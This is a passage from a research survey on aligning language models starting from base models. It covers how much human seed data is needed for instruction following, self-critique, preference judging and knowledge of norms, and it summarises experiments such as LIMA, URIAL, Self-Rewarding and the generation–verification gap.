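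Papers should also list any models used in other roles, such as Claude 2 here, and any human data added directly. The list would then include SALMON's human preferences, even though they were used only to train the reward model.

The exact checkpoint matters because the term "base model" can leave out a lot of a model's training. Jang and colleagues tested an older method that detects a teacher's influence by comparing a model with an earlier checkpoint. On mathematics prompts, the method identified R1 as the teacher for all 12 models when the checkpoint came from before training on R1's answers, but for only three when the checkpoint came from after that training.

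*IterAlign* (2024), a paper on constitutional training, lists Llama-2-chat and Vicuna under "Base Models", although both had already been fine-tuned. It reports that Llama-2-chat learned from over a million human annotations and Vicuna from about 70,000 conversations shared by users. It also describes Vicuna as not aligned with RLHF. That is true of Vicuna's own training, but the answers in those conversations came from ChatGPT, which had been through RLHF. In a training history, researchers should therefore also record who or what wrote the answers a model learned from and, if another model wrote them, how that model was trained. Where they cannot find this out, they should write "unknown", so that readers do not mistake a gap in the record for an absence of human labels.

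## Whether the seed supplies instruction following

A training history shows which human data went into a pipeline, but not what the pipeline gained from it. The most obvious gain is the ability to follow instructions, which raw base models often fail to do. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that these models tend to repeat the question, invent more questions or add background to it.

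Tuning might correct these habits by teaching the base model an ability it lacked, or by making it do reliably what the right prompt could already bring out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) treats this as the central question about post-training and notes that supervised fine-tuning can do either. For self-alignment, the answer determines how large the seed must be. If the base model already has the ability, a few exemplars could replace an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

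### Evidence that base models already have the ability

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned LLaMA-65B, the base model behind Dromedary, on 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 of these themselves, and took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and 50 from a public collection of language tasks. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

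Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated the model's answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with Text-Davinci-003. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its score. The experiment shows that tuning can be brief, though people still had to write or select every example.

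Lin and colleagues prompted base models instead of tuning them. Their method, URIAL, starts each request with a 1,011-token prompt containing a description of the assistant and three fixed examples. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the 4.47 of its tuned version, Llama 2-Chat. Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above its tuned version's 4.67, and 4.62 when the prompt had only one example.

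The style of the examples mattered a great deal. Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 when the example answers were correct but plain. The researchers had noticed that people prefer the polite, structured answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they rewrote their example answers to open warmly, list points and end with a summary. They were imitating tuned assistants, as were the people who wrote SELF-ALIGN's exemplars.

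Lin and colleagues also had a tuned model write answers and checked how the base model ranked each token. On average, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The differences were mostly in stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", and were largest near the start of the answer. But at each position the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, add that a weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet finding and correcting the other 5% could be very hard.

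Hewitt and colleagues ran a more direct test, which they call response tuning. They deleted the instructions from the LIMA examples and trained base models on the answers alone, so the training contained no information about which answer belongs to which request. They also tried training on a single narrow task, and a version with no training. The table compares the Llama 2 7B results with the same model tuned normally on LIMA. A 50% win rate would be a tie.

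| What was added to Llama 2 7B | Wins against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% |
| 1,030 answers without their instructions | 43.3% |
| 1,000 school maths problems with solutions | 23.7% |
| 571 poems with their titles | 22.9% |
| 374 requests for Python code with the code | 16.9% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |

A model trained only on poems still wrote ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The exception was a model trained on chess, which produced chess games whatever the request.

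The researchers also measured how often a model gives a higher probability to an instruction's own answer than to an answer to some other instruction. The base model did so 80.4% of the time and the tuned one 77.4%. So the base model can already match answers to requests, but it gives even more probability to text that is not an answer. Training on any reasonable set of answers makes answers in general more likely, and the model's existing ability to match them to requests then lets it follow instructions. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also reports that models trained on answers alone can process instructions.

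The three rules show how small the missing piece can be. For each possible next word w after the text x, the researchers multiplied the base model's probability by one from their rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the results add up to one. The rules make stopping more likely as the answer grows, penalise repetition, and raise or lower the probability of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should". The resulting answers were coherent but often poor, and the model still lost three quarters of its comparisons.

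### Where prompted base models fall short

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on three base models, and it scored well on a test they had assembled themselves. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried the same prompt on more models with MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up.

| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned |
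|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, prompting beat tuning only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, which Lin and colleagues had also used. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the prompted score barely changed, while the tuned score rose by 1.6 points. Meta's later tuning evidently added something that prompting with three examples does not bring out.

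The follow-up question was harder for every prompted model. Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because all three examples were single exchanges. When they extended the examples to two turns, using GPT-4o to write the second, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, which closed almost half the gap.

Adding high-quality examples to the prompt raised first-turn scores until it held about 20 to 30, after which scores levelled off. With Mistral 7B v0.2, fine-tuning on the same examples worked about as well as prompting up to 50 examples and better beyond that. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match prompting's best score. But fine-tuning did better on the second turn for both models, even though its training examples, like those in the prompt, were single exchanges.

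Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. Choosing tokens more randomly made the base model much worse but hardly affected the tuned version. A pipeline that compares several answers to one prompt needs some randomness, so examples or tuning are more useful there than these two scores suggest.

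### What tuning adds

Other critics tested the hypothesis on harder tasks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares Llama 3 8B trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific examples worked far better on school maths and multi-step questions. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the gap between base and tuned models is stylistic, but suggests that reasoning may be less superficial. These findings count against the broad claim that a change of format is enough for every task, but count less against the narrower claim about instruction following, because a model can understand a request and still get the maths wrong.

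Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the dispute by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights, so program length can measure both URIAL and fine-tuning. Under the hypothesis, many difficult tasks need only a very short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

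On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the best score with Olmo3-7B was 68.5% from the pretrained checkpoint and 26.6% from random weights. Reaching 68.5% took about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. After post-training, bits beyond the first 10,000, a little over a kilobyte, made almost no difference. This suggests that pretraining makes good instruction following possible and post-training reduces the information needed to reach it. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of post-training, because the model's developers had included IFEval training data in it.

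The result for a smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, is less favourable to the hypothesis. Its pretrained checkpoint scored at most 49.6%, compared with 70.5% after post-training. The model may have learned something new in post-training, although a better method of adapting the base checkpoint might have narrowed the gap.

Recent work has also weakened the case for treating reasoning as an exception. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of Olmo-3-7B's answers, making the first a full stop with two line breaks and the second "Okay". Accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%, and that training had mostly changed the choice of opening tokens.

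They traced the effect to mid-training, where "Okay" opened 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples. When they replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and repeated the training, opening an answer with "Chicken" raised accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%. A similar edit made "Think duck duck goose" work about as well as "Think step by step". An instruction can therefore work on a base model because developers put matching examples in its training data.

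Success from a current base model does not show that one from 2022 would have succeeded, because current pretraining data can include text written by tuned models. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included questions and answers written by tuned Qwen2 models. Still, Askell and colleagues got their 2021 model to act as an assistant by using a very long prompt.

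### Four ways a base model can spoil its own training data

A pipeline can tolerate more bad answers than a chatbot because a developer can discard them before training, but those that pass the filter do lasting damage to the model. *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a Stanford student project by Zhang, describes an earlier attempt to run Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B. The model became less harmful, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46 and the final version collapsed into repetition. Zhang attributes the collapse to noisy revisions that spread into the preference data and reports that filtering them out prevents it.

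Format is the easiest failure to fix, because plain-text examples show the model the layout without tuning. Chat models receive requests wrapped in special markers, which a base model may never have learned. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given these markers, so the researchers switched to plain text. Readable templates can fail too. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths tests when given the bare question, but 0.0% with a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. The same template made Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer, so developers have to test the layout on each model. Gibberish is easy to filter out, but a model that turns one question into a list of questions can fill a dataset with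 fluent text that doesn't answer the question.

A base model also has no fixed role. It may write the user's next message, or answer in the voice of someone posting on a forum. Zhou and colleagues removed Stack Exchange answers written in the first person to keep the style of an assistant. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) notes that post-training establishes the convention that "I" is the user and "you" is the model, so the researchers reworded their prompts for the base model. The assistant's character seems to begin forming before post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity that marks this character in tuned models. When the researchers added the pattern to the matching base models, those models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people. The association with being an AI came later in training.

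A base model can learn whose turn it is from exemplars with labelled speakers. Such exemplars also helped the tuned model in Constitutional AI, which sometimes wrote a critique in place of a revision. They are less dependable over several turns, which is a problem because the critique is the model's second turn in a conversation and the revision is its third. If the model loses track, the dataset pairs a harmful request with a comment instead of a revised response, and a model trained on that dataset learns to reply the same way. Brief tuning has worked better over several turns. When trained on single exchanges alone, LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns of live conversation. With 30 conversations added to its training data, it failed in 1 of 46.

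The model must also stop when the answer is complete. If it runs on into another question and answer, fine-tuning on that output teaches the next model to do the same. The stopping rule was the most important of Hewitt and colleagues' three rules, since removing it cut the win rate from 24.4% to 10.4%. With exemplars, a developer can cut the text wherever the next speaker's label appears, and training on the trimmed answers then teaches the model to stop by itself. Zhou and colleagues added a new token to mark the end of each turn, because the existing end-of-text token might already have had another meaning for the model. Answers can also be too short, and SELF-ALIGN needed verbose cloning to lengthen them.

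Failure to obey a long prompt is the hardest failure to notice, because the answer may be fluent and complete but ignore the constitution. The developer then removes the prompt and trains the network on an ordinary answer as if it followed the constitution. When Zhao and colleagues removed the written rules from URIAL's prompt, the MT-Bench scores hardly changed, whereas removing examples lowered the first-turn score. MT-Bench does not test most of those rules, so they may still have affected safety. But Lin and colleagues' own safety scores also suggest that the examples matter. With the same rules in the prompt, Llama 2 7B scored 4.29 for safety with three examples and 4.97 with eight, including an extra one about safety.

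An exemplar should therefore show a principle being applied, as SELF-ALIGN's do, and its answer must match its question. When Zhao and colleagues paired each answer in the prompt with the wrong question, Mistral 7B v0.2's first-turn score fell from 6.99 to 5.04, below its score with no examples. For prompts with many exact requirements, brief tuning is probably safer, because Olmo3-7B's best IFEval score required megabytes of adaptation and a prompt holds only kilobytes.

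### How small the seed can be

One to five well-written exemplars are enough for a base model with 65 to 70 billion parameters to produce usable single answers. Llama 2 70B needed one, and Dromedary's base model needed five. For a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three exemplars give a reasonable start, and about 20 or 30 provide most of the improvement possible from prompting.

Brief tuning is easier to justify when a pipeline has several turns of critique and revision. About 1,000 examples, including 30 conversations, were enough to tune a 65-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues found that training a 7-billion-parameter model was steadier with at least 2,000 examples. Both sets are far smaller than the million or more labels used for Llama 2-Chat, so a pipeline does not need a model like that just to follow instructions.

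There is little evidence for models below 7 billion parameters. SmolLM3's results suggest that a small base model may need to be taught to follow instructions. But the developer bledden reports in *Constitutional AI from Base Models* that the method "works mechanically" from Llama-3.2-3B, a recent base model that may already have seen plenty of assistant text.

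## Whether the seed supplies the ability to critique and judge

A base model that can follow instructions can write answers, but self-alignment also requires the model to tell good answers from bad ones. It must be able to choose the better of two answers, identify what is wrong with an answer, and rewrite it.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) treats naming a fault in an answer and rewriting the answer as separate tasks. In one example, an answer describes the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten answer places the kingdom in Minecraft. A model might rate the first answer as poor without being able to explain why, or it might be able to fix the fault once someone has pointed it out but never find it alone.

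### Choosing between two answers

Choosing is the easiest of the three for a base model. In Constitutional AI, the judge only has to supply probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)". It doesn't have to write a judgment, keep to a format or stop in the right place, so the usual failings of base models do little harm. The label depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If "(A)" has a probability of 0.003 and "(B)" has 0.001, the label favours A by three to one, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else.

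These probabilities also show how confident the judge is. Bai and colleagues found them reasonably well calibrated, so when the judge gives an answer a 75% chance of being better, it is right about three quarters of the time. Training on the probabilities worked much better than training on the same values rounded to 0 or 1.

Bai and colleagues tested whether models could judge well enough to replace people, using 438 pairs of answers, each at the end of a conversation with an assistant. They took 221 pairs from earlier work by Askell and colleagues, on which the best models already chose correctly well over 90% of the time. They wrote the other 217 to be harder. Most of these concern subtle harms, and in some the better answer is helpful and harmless while the worse one is evasive.

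"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" compared language models answering multiple-choice questions with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The language models improved with size. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger ones significantly, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the language models had not quite caught up with the preference models, but the trend suggested that bigger ones would.

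This is good evidence that much of the ability to choose comes from pretraining. The evidence is weaker for judging with step-by-step reasoning, because Bai and colleagues preferred the helpful-only model for that in their pipeline. The test may also be easier than real training data, since the researchers wrote many of the pairs to have a clear answer. Sun and colleagues read probabilities from their self-aligned model in the same way, and it agreed with crowdworkers about harm only 54.3% of the time.

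### What scoring examples add

Self-Rewarding measures most directly what a seed adds to judging. Its judge must write a short justification and then a score out of five, which is harder than choosing a letter. Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on held-out Open Assistant prompts, each with about three answers that people had ranked. The main measure is how often the model's scores put two answers in the same order as the human ranking.

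| Model | Training | Pairs in the right order | Whole ranking right | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,200 human answers | 65.1% | 10.1% | 0.253 |
| M1 | The same answers and 1,630 scoring examples | 78.7% | 13.1% | 0.279 |
| M2 | M1 plus one round of self-scored pairs | 80.4% | 14.3% | 0.331 |
| M3 | M2 plus a second round | 81.7% | 14.3% | 0.349 |

The scoring examples account for 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained on pairs. Two rounds of self-training added the other 3 points, with no new scoring examples. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model became a better judge in those rounds because it became better at following instructions in general.

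The rank correlation, by contrast, rose more in the later rounds (0.070) than with the scoring examples (0.026). The examples may have mainly taught the model to use the scale properly, and finer judgment may have come later. Without them, the model tended to give almost every answer a 4, and answers with the same score cannot be ranked.

The way the researchers made the examples also suggests that the seed drew out an existing skill. The baseline model wrote all the evaluations. The researchers kept those whose scores matched the human rankings, and also discarded some examples with the most common score. People therefore selected from judgments the model could already make, rather than demonstrating how to judge.

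The wording of the rubric mattered even more than the examples. Yuan and colleagues first tried the rubric that Li and colleagues had used for instruction backtranslation, in which the model picks one of five described levels of quality. With this rubric, the baseline ordered only 26.6% of pairs correctly, and its rankings correlated negatively with the human ones. The same model reached 65.1% with the new rubric, which adds a point for each quality the answer has. This rubric was only a few sentences written by people, but the 38.5-point gain was almost three times the gain from 1,630 training examples. Yuan and colleagues think the old rubric made it hard for the model to break the judgment into parts.

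Weak judging soon limits how much a model can learn from its own output. Without the scoring examples, there were only 541 usable preference pairs in the first round and 429 in the second.

However, the experiment shows what scoring examples add to a lightly tuned model, not how well a raw base model can judge. Yuan and colleagues did not test the base model, M0, so the 65.1% already includes the effect of 3,200 human answers. The test also favours the scoring examples, because both came from Open Assistant.

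### Naming faults and fixing them

The written critiques in Constitutional AI may not be essential. Bai and colleagues compared their usual procedure, in which the model criticises an answer before rewriting it, with one that skips the critique. They scored the results with a preference model trained on human judgments about harm. Critiquing first made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models.

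The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store and the model gives practical tips. The first critique correctly objects to this, and the revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. By the second revision, the answer states that stealing is illegal, yet the third critique recommends adding this. The fourth critique states that the talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the final revision removes it.

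Most of the improvement in this example came from the first revision, as the researchers usually found. They kept the critiques partly because critiques make the model's reasoning easier to inspect and might help with less obvious harms.

All these critiques came from a helpful-only model, so the comparison provides little direct evidence about base models. It does suggest that a pipeline built on a large base model could skip the critique. That would remove one turn from the conversation and the risk that the model writes a critique where the researchers want a revision. A small base model would gain more from critiques but is probably less able to write them.

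The prewritten requests may have caused some of the false criticisms, because many of them ask the model to identify specific ways its answer is harmful, whether or not it is. Saunders and colleagues also made their models criticise every answer, even a perfect one. However, they separately measured the probability that an answer had a flaw by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", just as Constitutional AI compares "(A)" and "(B)". A developer can use this score to decide whether to ask for a critique. A similar score estimates whether a finished critique is valid and helpful.

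Saunders and colleagues used a large human-written seed to train their models to critique and judge. They collected tens of thousands of critiques, rewrites and judgments about summaries, and trained each model on all the tasks together. Human reviewers found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see the model's critiques.

Training on a seed of human critiques does not make up for a weak starting model. Larger models trained this way wrote more helpful critiques than smaller ones, and on most tasks they were better at criticising their own answers, even though the faults in those answers were harder to spot. Large models could also use their critiques to improve their summaries, while small models showed no improvement.

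This seems to conflict with Bai and colleagues' finding that critiques helped small models most, but the two groups made different comparisons. Bai and colleagues compared revisions made with and without a critique, while Saunders and colleagues compared revisions with the original answers. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since deleting harmful advice is easier than finding a fact that a summary left out. For large models, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques beat direct rewriting when a good one was selected from several, so an average critique may add little even when the best of several is useful.

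Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models detect flaws with how well they explain them. They found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. This favours judging by probabilities in self-alignment, because a written critique may omit flaws the model can detect.

### When judging beats answering

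Filtering a model's answers through its own judgment helps only if the answers it approves are better than its average answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation–verification gap. In slightly simplified notation,

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that judges them, and J is the average score of a set of answers. In self-training, f and g are the same model. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets it right 50 times. It then approves 60 of its answers, of which 36 are right. Accuracy among the approved answers is 60%, so the gap is 10 percentage points.

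A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one point, however well it judges. The researchers therefore also calculate a relative gap, which for each question is

relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

In the example, this is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. Filtering alone has achieved a fifth of the possible improvement.

The gap limits how much a model can improve by learning from its own judgments. If training reproduces the filtered answers accurately, the next model should improve by about the size of the gap. If the gap is zero, training on the filtered answers should bring no improvement.

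Scores can still rise for other reasons. In one experiment, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by more than their gap after the first round because they had learned to put the answer in the required format. Base models can gain a lot from learning the format, so a rising benchmark score does not prove that they judged their answers well.

Song and colleagues ran their main experiments on base models to keep the effects of post-training out of the results. Each model's prompt contained four worked examples, and the model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged every one. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For these results, the model judged each answer by writing a short justification and a score out of ten, and the researchers kept the answers with high scores.

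| Base model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, percentage points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.6% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.6% | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.4% | 3.4 | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 2.1 | 6.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.2% | 2.6 | 13.2% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The relative gap generally rises with pretraining computation. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation, so each doubling would add about the same amount. The pattern has exceptions. For instance, the relative gap was 6.9% for Qwen-1.5 4B but 5.5% for Qwen-1.5 7B.

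The paper states that small models, such as Llama 2 7B, cannot improve themselves. But in its own results, that model had a small positive gap with seven of the eight filters tested, though a gap of a fraction of a point has little practical use.

The method of judging also matters. For Qwen-1.5 14B, selecting answers by the probability of the word "Correct" lowered accuracy by 5.6 points under one threshold, while asking for a justification and a verdict raised it by 1.8. For the 7B model in the same family, the probability method raised accuracy more, by 7.4 points compared with 4.1. A base model doesn't have to write a judgment when the probability method is used, but developers need to check that the method works for their model. Requiring an answer to pass two kinds of check often helped.

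The written scores had the same weakness as those in Self-Rewarding. In every model whose scores the researchers plotted, the most common score was 10 out of 10.

Self-judgment helps little on some tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering its answers changed this by less than a third of a point. A model that has not learned a fact has no good way to check it. On 4-by-4 sudokus, only a few of the largest models had a substantial gap, even though checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen maths solutions checked during pretraining, but not sudokus.

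They did not test judgments about harm or helpfulness. A base model can improve by judging itself if these judgments are like checking a calculation, but if they depend on facts or norms the model never learned, more rounds of judging won't supply those.

The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of all sizes. The models' answers also became less varied, because the models settled on wrong answers that they had approved. Filtering by the correct answers prevented this loss of variety, but using a larger model as the judge did not. In other tests, a more capable judge did produce a larger gap.

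### Labels from a base model's own consistency

Most of these experiments judge answers one at a time. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gets better results from base models by having them label a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where I(D) counts contradictions, such as labels stating both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another:

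P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example, such as a claim that one answer is better than another, and yᵢ is its label, true or false. To calculate each term, the researchers put the other labelled examples in the prompt and measure the probability that the model assigns to yᵢ.

The paper illustrates the idea with four claims. Two compare honesty with lying, in opposite directions, and two compare writing correct code with cheating on software tests. A set of labels that always favours the dishonest option is as consistent as the right set, so avoiding contradictions is not enough to find the right labels. But the pretrained model assigns a higher probability to honesty and correct code being the harmless options. Once one of these labels is in the prompt, the other becomes easier to predict.

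The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the model labels another example using the existing labels, and the algorithm resolves any contradictions. The algorithm keeps the change if the total score rises. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search could return to earlier labels and correct them.

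The researchers then fine-tuned base Llama 3.1 models on these labels and compared them with the same models trained on labels from other sources. They used the 8B model for the maths task and the 70B model for the others.

| Task | Base model, no labelled examples | Correct labels | Crowdworkers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | The base model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 48% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
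| Judging truthfulness | 60% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 50% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The first column shows why a simple test can underestimate a base model. Even with a long prompt designed to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, the models judged little better than chance. Yet they could produce labels good enough to train on, without any human labels, so they already had the ability but a single question did not bring it out.

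In another test, the researchers randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as the model's own. The model's own labels still worked much better, so these models' tolerance of noisy data does not fully explain the results. Removing the check for contradictions made little difference on truthfulness, but on the comparisons of helpfulness and harm, it almost always led the model to give every example the same label.

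*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why consistent labels can be accurate. It shows that the most coherent set of labels is the one with the shortest description, given what a model already predicts. Arbitrary patterns take more information to describe, so choosing labels this way discourages them. The theory also supports using a pretrained model for the predictions, because it is the best available approximation of the process that produced the data. The guarantee is about worst-case accuracy, so it does not mean that a base model will always judge better in practice.

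The method fails when the desired standard is one the model would not apply on its own. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. Its labels matched the preference no more often than chance. A constitution could solve this problem by stating the preference, but the researchers expect that developers would still have to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

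Human labels were also better for some difficult comparisons. With 5,000 training pairs, a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet did better on average when trained on human labels than on labels it made itself. On two of the hardest test sets, which covered chat and mathematics, the version trained on human labels reached 66% while most others were close to chance. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, the self-made labels had a slight advantage. For both models, 5,000 self-made labels beat 512 human labels, so the case for self-made labels is stronger when human labels are scarce.

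### Base and tuned models compared

An expensive tuned judge is not always better than a base model. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave lower accuracy on all three tasks than training on the base model's labels, even though GPT-4o labelled each example ten times and the researchers took the majority answer. The comparison is not quite even, since GPT-4o labelled each example separately while the base model could use its other labels as context.

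Song and colleagues compare base and tuned versions of the same models on sudoku. Tuning made almost no difference to Qwen-2 7B, whose gap was close to zero in both versions. The 72B base model solved 8.8% of puzzles, and 25.8% of the solutions it approved were correct. The tuned version solved slightly fewer, 8.2%, but 31.1% of its approved solutions were correct. On this task, tuning made the 72B model, already a capable judge, somewhat better, but the increase from 7 to 72 billion parameters mattered far more.

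Song and colleagues' other comparisons are harder to interpret. The relative gap rose steadily with model size among the tuned Llama 2 models, of which there were only three, but not among the tuned Qwen models. They also point out that some developers already use self-improvement during post-training, so a further round may gain less.

Tuned models can still need outside help to judge answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models a reference answer from GPT-4o to use when choosing between two answers. With careful instructions on how to use the reference, the models agreed with human choices 79.1% of the time on average, compared with 73.7% for the best prompt the researchers wrote without a reference.

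The instructions were essential. With an older prompt that gave little guidance, accuracy was 74.0% with GPT-4o's reference and 73.3% when each judge wrote its own, a difference within the margin of error. As with Yuan and colleagues' two rubrics, a judge's score depended heavily on how the researchers explained the task, so a low score with one prompt is weak evidence that a model can't judge.

Shi and colleagues then used the method to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on reference answers from DeepSeek-V3, a larger tuned model, and then had it judge its own answers using those references. Judging with references raised scores by an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard compared with judging without them. The model being trained still makes every judgment, but it judges against DeepSeek-V3's answers, so the human labels used to train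 DeepSeek-V3 become part of the supervision it inherits.

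## Whether the seed supplies knowledge of norms

A model that judges answers for harm or dishonesty must know what people consider harmful or dishonest and be able to apply a stated principle to a particular case. The finished assistant must also tend to act on that principle. A model can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, it may know that people condemn reading someone else's email, and recognise that a request for a colleague's email password breaks a rule against doing so, yet still explain how to get the password.

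A base model may well have knowledge of norms without a disposition to follow them. Its training text includes people condemning theft and people explaining how to steal, and it learns to predict both. If it has that knowledge, self-alignment mainly has to train the model to act on judgments it can already make, and the seed need not teach right and wrong from scratch.

### Choosing the harmless answer

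Sun and colleagues compared LLaMA-65B with several assistants on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The test has about 200 questions, split roughly evenly among four categories. For each question, the researchers measure which of two answers the model is more likely to prefer, so guessing would score 0.50.

| | LLaMA-65B, untuned | Alpaca-65B | Dromedary before verbose cloning | Dromedary, final | ChatGPT |
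|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The untuned model already scored better than chance on the questions about harm. Alpaca, which was trained on Text-Davinci-003's answers, gained 5 points, but that is only two or three questions and could be luck. Dromedary gained 20 points, while its scores for helpfulness and honesty hardly changed.

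A base model can therefore come close to ChatGPT at recognising the less harmful answer without a tuned assistant as its teacher. But SELF-ALIGN's principles and exemplars also contain norms, so this result doesn't show that LLaMA had learned everything it needed in pretraining. Under the first principle, for example, the assistant should "actively discourage users from engaging in illegal, immoral, or harmful topics". Alpaca is also a weak baseline for harmlessness, since its training data consisted mostly of ordinary tasks.

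All the open models in the table come from one family, but starting performance varied even within that family. In the side experiment for SALMON, the LLaMA-2 base model scored 86% overall before any tuning, higher than either version of Dromedary.

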